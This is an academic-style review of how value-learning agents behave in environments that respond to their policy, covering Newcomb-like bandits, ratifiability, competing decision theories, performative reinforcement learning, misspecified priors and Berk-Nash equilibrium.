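Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Ratifiability is more reassuring in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the opponent in such a game can see the agent's policy and plays a best reply to it, any ratifiable policy gives the agent the largest reward it can guarantee itself.

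### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy agent in Death in Damascus cannot converge, because the only ratifiable policy is a fair coin flip and the agent always puts nearly all its probability on one city. While the agent favours Damascus, Death is nearly always there too, so the agent's rare trips to Aleppo almost always yield a reward of 10. The agent then comes to favour Aleppo, and Death starts going there instead. With ε = 0.01, the agent survives on about 2% of days and averages 0.2, while flipping a fair coin would average 5. Spending half its days in each city over the long run doesn't help, because Death knows which city the agent favours today.

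A softmax agent can keep mixing if its estimates are close together. Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability x, the expected reward is 10 − 5x for going and 10x for staying. These are equal at x = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the optimal one, with an expected reward of about 6.7. To stay at this policy, a softmax agent with temperature β must estimate Aleppo's value to be about 0.69β higher than Damascus's. As the temperature falls, this gap narrows, and smaller errors in the estimates can change the policy substantially.

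In the experiment, the temperature at step n was n^−α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. Each value of α, spaced 0.025 apart, was tested with 20,000 runs of 5,000 steps, and each of a finer set of values between 0.5 and 0.55 with 510,000 runs. A run counted as converged if its final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. An agent stuck on always going to Aleppo would have an estimate near 5. The softmax agent reliably reached the optimal policy when the cooling was slow enough.

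Bell and colleagues repeatedly found a kink in the success rate at α = 0.5, and they do not think it is an artefact. The kink may occur because the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^−0.5. If the agent cools faster than that, its temperature drops below the noise in its estimates.

Slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action bandit, the Repellor Problem, in which the expected reward of action i is

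π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 × 13³ × π(aᵢ) × (π(a₁) − ¼)(π(a₂) − ¼)(π(a₃) − ¼)

where action 1 follows action 3, and the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least ¼. The first term makes each action pay more when the next one is likely. The second is a bonus for mixing, and it is larger for actions that are already likely. Choosing all three equally often is the only ratifiable policy. It is also optimal, at about 2.03 per round, while policies that earn no bonus get at most one third.

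Near the even mix, whichever action is slightly more likely also has a slightly higher expected reward. The agent's estimate of that action's value rises, and a softmax agent with a low temperature turns this small lead into a much larger lead in probability. This pushes the agent away from the only policy it could converge to. By Theorem 6, the agent's policy almost surely never converges if it keeps exploring, updates every action at the same learning rate, and becomes ever more sensitive to differences between its estimates, as a softmax agent does when its temperature tends to zero.

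Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors is a more natural example than the Repellor Problem, whose predictor is hard to imagine in reality. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents do not converge in this game, but they could not prove it. They support the conjecture with five simulated runs, and they also simulated five runs of an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01. In the ε-greedy runs, the share of rounds spent on rock kept rising and falling, with each swing longer than the last. After a long stretch of rock, paper has the best record, so the agent switches to paper, and later to scissors. Five runs cannot rule out very slow convergence, and convergence was often slow even in the simple problems where it did occur.

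In this game, the agent is better off if it doesn't converge. The only ratifiable policy is the even mix, which wins, draws and loses equally often and averages −3, the worst of any policy. An agent that always plays rock draws every round and gets 0, and the ε-greedy agent, which nearly always draws, averages about −0.09. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, an agent that fails to converge loses almost all the reward it could get. So we can't tell how well a learner does just from knowing that it never converges.

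### The parallel with fictitious play

Game theorists had already seen these patterns in fictitious play, in which each player keeps choosing the best reply to the mix of moves the others have made. Just as a value learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it may not converge at all, using a two-player game resembling rock-paper-scissors. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes how play in Shapley's game spirals away from the only equilibrium into a cycle of six pairs of moves. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) confirms this in simulation for the opening moves Shapley assumed. The players stay on each pair of moves for exponentially longer stretches, much like the ε-greedy agent's lengthening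 swings.

Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, discusses a closer match to the loss-averse game, symmetric rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more than a win adds. There, a continuous version of fictitious play cycles forever unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium. The loss-averse game easily meets this condition, since a loss subtracts 10 and a win adds 1. This makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the players in this model know how every move would do against the current mix. A value learner sees only the rewards of the moves it makes, and its opponent responds to its current policy.

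Viossat also constructed games with six moves in which, from almost every starting point, play abandons every move that the only equilibrium uses. If a similar result held for value learners, knowing the ratifiable policies of an NDP would sometimes not help us predict which actions a learner keeps taking. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an efficient test for which cycles are stable, and cite earlier work showing that players can earn far more on a cycle than at the equilibrium.

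Fictitious play does converge in some classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games, but it may not settle on a single equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games with many equilibria in which play reaches the set of equilibria but keeps moving through it.

### How often the agent takes each action

Even if an agent's policy never converges, the share of rounds in which it takes each action might. Bell and colleagues studied this in one-state problems, for agents whose exploration fades to zero. Their Theorem 7 states that if the shares converge, all actions with a share above zero must have the same expected reward when the agent always takes them. As exploration fades, the agent takes an action almost only when its policy is to take that action nearly always, so its estimate of the action's value approaches the expected reward under that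 policy. If always taking one of these actions yielded less than always taking another, the agent would eventually stop choosing it.

In Death in Damascus, always going to the same city gives a reward of 0, so both cities can keep a positive share of the agent's choices in the long run. In the asymmetric version, always going to Aleppo gives 5 and always staying in Damascus gives 0, so an ε-greedy agent's long-run shares cannot match the optimal policy's two thirds and one third.

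Theorem 8 adds that if several actions keep a positive share, then for each of them, some other action must look at least as good while the agent keeps playing the first. Otherwise the agent would eventually stop switching. Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors meets both conditions, since always playing the same move gives a reward of 0 and switching to another move would give more. But the shares kept swinging in the simulations, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee convergence.

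Theorem 9 concerns actions that the agent keeps exploring but whose share of its choices falls to zero. If exploration is spread evenly enough, such an action must satisfy one of two conditions. Either it looks no better than one of the agent's usual actions while the agent is following that usual action, or always taking it gives less reward than always taking the usual actions. Two-boxing in the Newcomb bandit satisfies the second condition, because always two-boxing gives a reward of 5 and always one-boxing gives 10. The theorem therefore does not rule out a learner that one-boxes almost all the time, although Theorem 2 rules out its policy converging to one-boxing.

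For example, suppose an agent estimates each action's value by averaging all its past rewards. It has one-boxed in each of its first 100 rounds, with a 1% chance each time of exploring instead. Because of that chance, the predictor left the opaque box empty once, so the agent's estimate for one-boxing is 9.9. It then tries two-boxing for the first time and gets 15, so it switches. The predictor responds to the new policy, and the agent gets only 5 in each of the next two rounds. Its average for two-boxing falls from 15 to 10 and then to 8.3, so it goes back to one-boxing. Later explorations cause similar brief switches, and the agent still earns close to 10 on average. The policy never converges, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

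This depends on a long record of successful one-boxing, which the learner that started at p = 0.5 never had, and on how the agent averages rewards. If it gives recent rewards much more weight, a single unlucky round of one-boxing during a detour can lower its estimated value for one-boxing enough that the estimate for two-boxing stays higher permanently.

### How far the results reach

Bell and colleagues chose examples that depend on the policy as strongly as possible, to make the effects easy to see. They expect weaker dependence in most real situations, since most of what surrounds a self-driving car, for example, reacts only to the car's actions. The Newcomb bandit shows why the strength of the dependence matters. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability kp + (1 − k)/2, where k measures how much the policy counts. Always one-boxing then earns 10k − 5 more per round than always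 two-boxing. If k is below one half, this difference is negative, and a learner that ends up two-boxing has found the optimal policy. At k = 0.6, such a learner loses 1 per round, compared with 5 in the original bandit.

Value learning can also succeed when the dependence is strong, as the asymmetric Death in Damascus experiment shows. Bell and colleagues add that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some value learners find the optimal policy, which is to play each move with equal probability. Bell and colleagues want to build on value learning partly because of these successes and partly because it is a mature method.

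The theorems also have limits. For agents that use a neural network instead of a table, Theorem 2 applies only if the network's estimates converge to the true values, which is not guaranteed. The results on action shares cover only problems with one state. None of the theorems gives a speed of convergence, and all of them concern agents that learn action values without a model of the environment. Agents that adjust their policy directly need a separate analysis.

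In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) have since proposed testing an agent on a battery of environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments. Bell and colleagues had suggested adding imperfect memory to NDPs, because forgetful agents face closely related problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies algorithms for forgetful agents. One of its solution concepts treats the agent at different moments as separate players and, like ratifiability, has links to Nash equilibrium.

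The closest continuation comes from performative reinforcement learning, where rewards and transitions also depend on the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a policy as *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. This is the same as strong ratifiability, apart from states the policy never reaches and any extra terms in the objective. The paper studies repeated retraining, in which the designer deploys a policy, finds the best policy for the environment as it now behaves, deploys that one, and so on.

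In the Newcomb bandit, repeated retraining reaches two-boxing after one round and stays there. In Death in Damascus, it can alternate between the two cities forever. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly enough and the objective includes a suitable regulariser, an added term that discourages extreme policies. A common regulariser rewards the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. In Death in Damascus, retraining with this term converges to the fair coin from every starting point only if the term's weight is at least 5, half the reward for survival.

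*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends retraining to environments that take time to adapt, as drivers or users probably would. Unlike the theorems of Bell and colleagues, the results in both papers guarantee convergence, but only to stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all the earlier methods they review aim for a stable policy, even though it can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount. They prove that their own algorithm approaches the optimal policy for a regularised objective, provided the regulariser is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response to the policy.

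## Is it irrational to settle on the lower-paying policy?

If a value learner's policy converges in the Newcomb bandit, it converges to always two-boxing, which earns 5 per round, although always one-boxing would earn 10. Earning less may not make the policy irrational, since many philosophers think two-boxing is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem even though it leaves people poorer. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. If the two-boxers are right, the learner does what a rational agent would do.

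### Two ways to evaluate an act

Both of the main theories tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines this as an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each of them. In the bandit, utility is just the reward. The theories disagree about which probabilities to use for facts that the act doesn't cause, such as whether the opaque box is full. If s is such a fact, and u(s, a) is the utility of act a when s holds, the value of a is

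- Σ P(s | a) × u(s, a) in evidential decision theory (EDT)
- Σ P(s) × u(s, a) in causal decision theory (CDT)

An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about whether the box is full. A CDT agent holds fixed everything that its act does not cause, so it assigns the same probability to a full box for both acts.

Suppose the agent in the Newcomb bandit doesn't know its own policy and thinks it equally likely that it always one-boxes or always two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing would show that the box is full and two-boxing would show that it is empty, so one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 5. Under CDT, the box has a 50% chance of being full either way, so one-boxing is worth 5 and two-boxing is worth 10.

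If the agent knows its p, EDT and CDT no longer disagree. An agent that knows it one-boxes half the time learns nothing about the box from the act it takes, so two-boxing is better by 5 under both theories. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT and CDT always lead to the same behaviour, but Oesterheld (2019) rejects that general claim in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*.

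The predictor doesn't have to be very good for the theories to disagree. With the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, an agent following EDT takes one box if it thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

EDT also gives counterintuitive recommendations. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Half the population has it, and 80% of infected people pet a kitten when they get the chance, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting has a utility of 1 and being infected has a utility of −10. Under EDT, petting is worth −7 and not petting −2, because petting is evidence of infection. Under CDT, they are worth −4 and −5. Most people side with CDT here because refusing to pet the kitten doesn't cure the infection.

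### The case for two-boxing

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) starts from the idea that a rational person asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. In the Newcomb bandit, two-boxing adds 5 whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can choose without knowing how likely the box is to be full. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes either way.

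One-boxers reply that they are the ones who get rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about having the million, because it wasn't in the box when they chose. He argues that the predictor reserved the riches for irrational people. Comparing the average earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers therefore means comparing people who faced different boxes. Among people who faced the same boxes, those who took both got more, whether or not the million was there.

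In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett reports and accepts a related point made by the philosopher James Joyce. The agent believes that nothing it does now can affect the prediction, so it sees itself as choosing between a fixed amount N and N + 1,000. It would be strange for the agent to ignore that belief just because other people in other circumstances did well.

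Lewis hoped to show that even one-boxers must accept that a predictor can reward irrationality, but he concluded that he couldn't. A predictor might announce that he will fill the box only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxing is evidence of a full box, which makes it rational under EDT after all. The same happens if it is two-boxing. If the two choices are equally good under EDT, neither is irrational, so he never fills the box, and two-boxing is better. The announcement contradicts itself in every case. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently regard the riches as a sign of rationality and two-boxers can consistently deny it.

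Part of the dispute concerns what "would happen" means. A one-boxer may reason backwards from her act to the past, saying that if she took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that people often reason this way in ordinary English. For example, we can say of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper accepts that causal theorists can stipulate a meaning that rules this out, but that doesn't settle whether an agent should maximise the resulting quantity.

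### Ratifiability as a requirement of rationality

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher most associated with EDT, proposed in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* that decisions should be ratifiable, partly to make EDT agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem. Only the decision to two-box meets this requirement, because an agent that has decided to one-box expects a full box and would do better to take both. The requirement is attractive because it seems irrational to make a decision you would want to reverse as soon as you had made it.

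One objection is that some problems have no ratifiable act. In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. If he decides to press, he has reason to think he will die, so he should not press, but if he decides not to, he has reason to think he is safe, so he should press. Letting Paul randomise might produce a ratifiable choice, as a coin does in Death in Damascus, but Barnett notes that some philosophers think this changes the problem.

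Other problems, such as the Coordination Game, have several ratifiable policies with different payoffs. A defender can add a rule to pick the best of them, but that rule does not follow from ratifiability.

In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only ratifiable policy earns less than always playing rock. This will convince people that settling on it is irrational only if they already think that an agent should judge its whole policy by what it earns. An agent that always plays rock faces an opponent that also plays rock, so it passes up a certain win with paper in every round. A causal theorist will say that this is the same mistake as passing up the 5 in the bandit.

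### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Several theories make that their starting point. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Demski and Garrabrant explain it with a card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and can show it to Bob. Bob states a probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best strategy, and Alice loses p² dollars.

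Suppose Alice draws a low card. Showing it costs her nothing, but if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs her 25 cents, because Bob then always says one half. Under UDT, Alice does what her earlier self would have committed her to do, so she hides the card even when it is low. In the Newcomb bandit, an updateless agent compares payoffs of 10 and 5 and always one-boxes.

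Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. A predictor who simulates the agent computes the same function. When the agent considers each possible output, it therefore assumes that the prediction would match, and it chooses one-boxing.

FDT differs from EDT in a blackmail case that Barnett discusses. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows the truth and predicts her perfectly sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. Under EDT she pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. Under FDT she refuses, because her decision does not affect whether the house has termites. A policy of paying would only ensure that she gets the letter when her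 house is sound, and then loses $1,000.

The main objection to FDT is that the function has only one output for each input, so the agent has to suppose something logically impossible to evaluate any other output. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what each choice would earn. If the program takes the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true because its first half is false. A program that searches for long enough can find a proof of that statement and take the $5 because of it. Barnett says that Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical.

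Barnett prefers to keep CDT and apply it to policies. The agent asks what having each policy would cause. Its policy causes the predictor's forecast but not a parasite or termites, so the agent takes one box, pets the kitten and refuses the blackmailer. The agent doesn't have to suppose anything logically impossible, since it could have had a different policy.

A critic may object that an agent chooses acts, not policies, or that asking about policies changes the problem. Barnett replies that an agent free to choose an act in every problem is in effect free to choose a policy, and that the theory still selects an act for the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem with a transparent second box is a harder case. Under Barnett's theory, the agent should still leave the thousand behind, even though it can see the million. A causal theorist sees this as wasting money, but Barnett sees it as part of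 being an agent that finds the million in the box.

### What committing in advance concedes

Causal theorists have a reply that seems to combine the advantages of both views. According to Barnett, Joyce accepts that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should become a one-boxer before the prediction, if she can. Once the prediction has been made, she should take both boxes. These recommendations are consistent because becoming a one-boxer and taking one box are different acts with different effects.

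Everitt and colleagues work through a case of this kind with versions of the theories for agents that make a series of choices. In their model, a hidden state of the world can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. They define one causal extension and two evidential ones:

- An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state.
- A policy-evidential agent treats its whole future policy as evidence.
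- A causal agent treats none of its present or future actions as evidence.

In the example, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The table shows the value of each plan in dollars.

| Plan | Both evidential theories | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and one-box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign and two-box | 699,000 | 699,000 |
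| Refuse and one-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse and two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse the contract because they would one-box without the threat of a fine. The causal agent knows it would otherwise two-box, so it pays $300,000 to bind itself to one-boxing. If the contract were offered after the prediction, signing it could no longer affect what is in the box, so the causal agent would refuse.

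A causal theorist who is willing to sign concedes that, by their own standard, one-boxing is the better policy to have if the agent can adopt it before the prediction, without conceding that one-boxing is rational afterwards. The same distinction applies to the Newcomb bandit, where the predictor responds to the agent's policy in every round. An agent following CDT would choose p = 1 if it could set p before the round began. The causal defence of two-boxing applies only to an act that comes after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. A causal theorist can therefore defend every act of the converged learner and still hold that it has the wrong policy.

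A developer who chooses a system's policy before release can also commit before the prediction is made, so CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all favour choosing a one-boxing policy in the bandit. The theories still give different recommendations when the prediction comes before any chance to commit, for example because the predictor studied an earlier system with the same decision procedure. An agent that follows CDT and can revise its policy after release may also undo the developer's choice.

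Applying a decision theory to policies instead of single actions does not always improve it. Everitt and colleagues extend the parasite example by adding a doctor who can cure the agent at a cost of 4. Without treatment, the agent may later meet a kitten. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, and values skipping the doctor at about −3.5. It therefore stays at home, even though the plan has no effect on the parasite.

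Everitt and colleagues also prove that intervening on the agent's entire future policy gives the same predictions as intervening on its next action alone. Their interventions fix the agent's future actions, which come after the prediction. This is compatible with Barnett's result, in which applying CDT to policies changes the answer, because Barnett's intervention changes a policy that already existed when the predictor made its forecast.

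### When an overseer computes the reward

So far the reward has come straight from the boxes. Oesterheld instead considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, which may be a person or a reward function. The overseer uses either EDT or CDT to score each act by the expected value of some goal. The agent also uses EDT or CDT, to choose the act it expects to score highest. The overseer and the agent may use different theories, so Oesterheld asks which one determines the agent's behaviour.

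The answer depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and the overseer sees how much money the agent made. The overseer needs no other information, so its decision theory makes no difference. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and an EDT agent takes only one.

Suppose the overseer never sees the money and scores the agent on its choice alone. An overseer that follows EDT gives 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box, whichever theory the agent itself follows. An overseer that follows CDT always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher, so the agent takes both boxes. Even a plain Q-learner would follow the overseer's theory here, because its reward for each action no longer depends on its policy.

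Seeing an agent one-box is therefore not enough to tell whether it reasons evidentially. Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer to make such judgements must have the overseer assign rewards before seeing the results, which makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer bases rewards on both the act and its results, developers need to align both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's. The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and knows how the overseer computes the reward. Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory describes existing learning algorithms.

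### What a decision-theoretic treatment has to specify

The theories give different answers in the Newcomb bandit because they differ on what the agent chooses, what it holds fixed, and the standpoint from which it evaluates the choice.

| Theory | Object of choice | What the agent holds fixed | Standpoint | Choice in the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT for acts | Act | Everything the act does not cause | After the prediction | Two-box |
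| EDT for acts | Act | Only facts on which the act gives no evidence | After the prediction | One-box, if unsure of its policy |
| Ratificationism | Decision | The prediction that matches the decision | After the decision, before the act | Two-box |
| CDT for policies | Policy | Everything the policy does not cause | Before the prediction | One-box |
| FDT | Output of a function | Everything that does not depend on the output | Present beliefs, with the prediction left open | One-box |
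| UDT | Policy | The beliefs of the earlier self | Before any observation | One-box |

Value learning implicitly settles all three. The learner ranks acts, and as its policy converges, its estimates come to hold the environment's response to that policy fixed. This matches ratificationism, although nobody programmed the learner to follow it.

"Policy" also needs an exact definition. Barnett describes a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. Registering last year would have earned you a $100 discount, but you can't remember whether you did. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. If p is the probability that you registered, joining is worth 100p − 50 dollars on average, so you should join only if p is at least one half. Under a theory that requires you to carry out your part of the best plan, you would have to join even if you had almost certainly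 not registered. Barnett avoids this by counting two policies as different only if they differ in the act you are deciding on now.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that choosing a policy from an earlier standpoint, as UDT does, makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might meet. An embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self may not have known enough to choose a policy for all of them.

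## What goes wrong when the true environment is outside the agent's models?

An agent that can't foresee every situation also can't list every way its world might work. A Bayesian learner depends on a list of such hypotheses and a prior, which gives each one a probability before any observations. The problem is *realizable* if the true environment is on the list; otherwise, the prior is *misspecified*.

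### What a grain of truth guarantees

A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment any probability above zero. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that if an agent with such a prior keeps following the same policy, its predictions merge with the truth. This means that the agent eventually gives nearly the right probabilities to everything that happens to it.

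A short calculation bounds the agent's total error. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 1/1000. The agent's prediction is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, so it gives any series of observations at least 1/1000 of its true probability. We can measure the error at each step by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the next observation's true probability to the agent's probability for it. The expected total error over all time is then at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

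The guarantee covers only what the agent observes under its own policy, so an agent that always pulls lever A may be wrong about lever B forever.

The grain of truth condition comes from game theory, where it is harder to meet. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, trace it to 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who learn each other's strategies. In their definition, a player's beliefs must not rule out anything that could happen when the other players use strategies from a given set. The set must also contain the player's best strategy given those beliefs, because the other players are reasoning in the same way.

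Rock-paper-scissors shows how easily a set fails this test. Suppose two players each believe that the other always makes the same move. In round one, Ann plays rock and Ben plays scissors. Ann is now certain that Ben will play scissors forever, so she plays rock again. Ben is certain that Ann will play rock forever, so he switches to paper. Ann has seen a move to which she gave probability zero, so she can't use Bayes' rule to update her beliefs. The best strategy for someone with these beliefs is to watch the other player's first move and then counter it, but neither player considered that the other might do this.

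Wyeth and colleagues cite several impossibility results for richer sets of strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) restores the grain of truth property for idealised agents that share a device called a reflective oracle.

### Why an embedded agent has no exact model

To update its hypotheses, an agent has to work out what each of them predicts, so it needs at least as much computing power as its most demanding hypothesis. A world that contains the agent involves all of the agent's computation and more, so an exact description of that world can't be one of the hypotheses. Gelb calls this obstacle *irreflexivity*. It also affects an agent that modifies itself, because the agent would need a perfect model of itself to foresee all the effects of a change.

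Other agents cause the same difficulty. If a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob himself. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism to deal with misspecification, made a similar argument in an interview on the podcast AXRP. She regards Newcomb's problem and its relatives as a special case of misspecification, because an agent can't fully predict an environment that contains something able to predict the agent. She also described a paradox in which an agent is told what it is going to do and may then do the opposite.

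Lacking an exact model is not always harmful. Weather forecasters use simplified models of the atmosphere and still make useful forecasts. The harm depends on how the agent's best available model differs from the true environment.

### A coin that lands in longer and longer runs

In Gelb's first example, an agent watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with an unknown bias. If the agent initially considers all biases equally likely, Bayes' rule reduces to Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n flips, the agent's probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

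If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the prior is misspecified and the estimate converges to one half. The agent misses a perfectly predictable pattern, but one half is the best approximation among its hypotheses.

The third sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

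| Run just ended | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability that the next flip is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 |
| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.65 |
| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 43/65 ≈ 0.66 |

At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that will not occur in the next run. It keeps favouring that outcome for about the first third of the next run. After the 16 heads, it favours heads for the next 11 flips, which all land tails. After the 32 tails, it favours tails for the next 21 flips, which all land heads.

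The agent also becomes more and more confident. After about a million flips, it is almost certain that it knows the coin's bias to within 0.002. By the end of the next run, it is just as certain of a very different bias. Laplace's rule still predicts nearly as well as the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight, but no fixed bias predicts this sequence well.

Kosoy said on AXRP that some guarantees still hold under misspecification if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable long-run distribution. For example, the share of heads settles at one half in the alternating sequence but keeps swinging between one third and two thirds in the doubling sequence. Kosoy considers ergodicity too strong an assumption for realistic environments.

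A programmer could fix this agent by adding the hypothesis that runs double in length, which takes only a few lines of code. Adding hypotheses can also help an embedded agent, but none of them can be a complete and true description of its world.

### A bet against someone who picks the question

In Gelb's second example, the environment responds to the agent. In each round, Omega asks Bob one of two yes-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and Bob's bets.

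Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no effect on the true answer. He expects to be right half the time, so a bet seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and he accepts. But his bets would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong. His expected result per round is

1.1 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = −0.475

Over 100 rounds, the bettor loses $47.50 on average. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that seem fair to the bettor in advance but guarantee a loss.

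Bob is right that his bets don't change the answers, but they affect which question Omega asks. Bob has one joint probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, while the correct distribution depends on how he bets. If he always bets yes, Omega mostly asks questions whose answer is no, and if he always bets no, it does the reverse. According to Gelb, Bob must either accept an odd causal picture in which his bet influences the answer, or keep losing money. An agent that plans for the worst case over a set of distributions would refuse to bet.

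Not every learner would keep losing in this example. A simple value learner that averaged its rewards would find that betting pays −0.475 and refusing pays 0, so it would learn to refuse. The trap also depends on Omega foreseeing each bet. If Omega knew only the probabilities of Bob's choices, Bob could decide by tossing a fair coin. He would then be right half the time, whichever question Omega asked, and gain 5 cents per round on average.

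### Berk-Nash equilibrium

An agent that uses fixed MDPs to model a policy-dependent environment is misspecified, since none of its models lets the policy affect what an action leads to. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed a way to work out where learners with wrong models end up. For a single agent, a policy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

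- The policy is optimal for an agent with that belief.
- The belief gives probability only to the models that best fit the data the policy produces.

For a problem with one state, the fit of a model θ under a policy π is

K(π, θ) = Σ π(a) × E[ ln( Q(r | a) / Q_θ(r | a) ) ]

where the sum is over actions, Q is the true distribution of rewards, and Q_θ is the model's distribution. This is the KL divergence again, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. The best-fitting models have the smallest K. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule moves all the probability to these models, because the odds against a worse model grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

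In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Esponda and Pouzo extended the definition to problems with many states. The weights in this version are the long-run shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. They proved that if a sufficiently impatient Bayesian learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. For more patient learners, the proof also requires that the learner expects no further observation to change its beliefs. Like the theorems of Bell and colleagues, these results describe where learning can end but do not guarantee that it ends.

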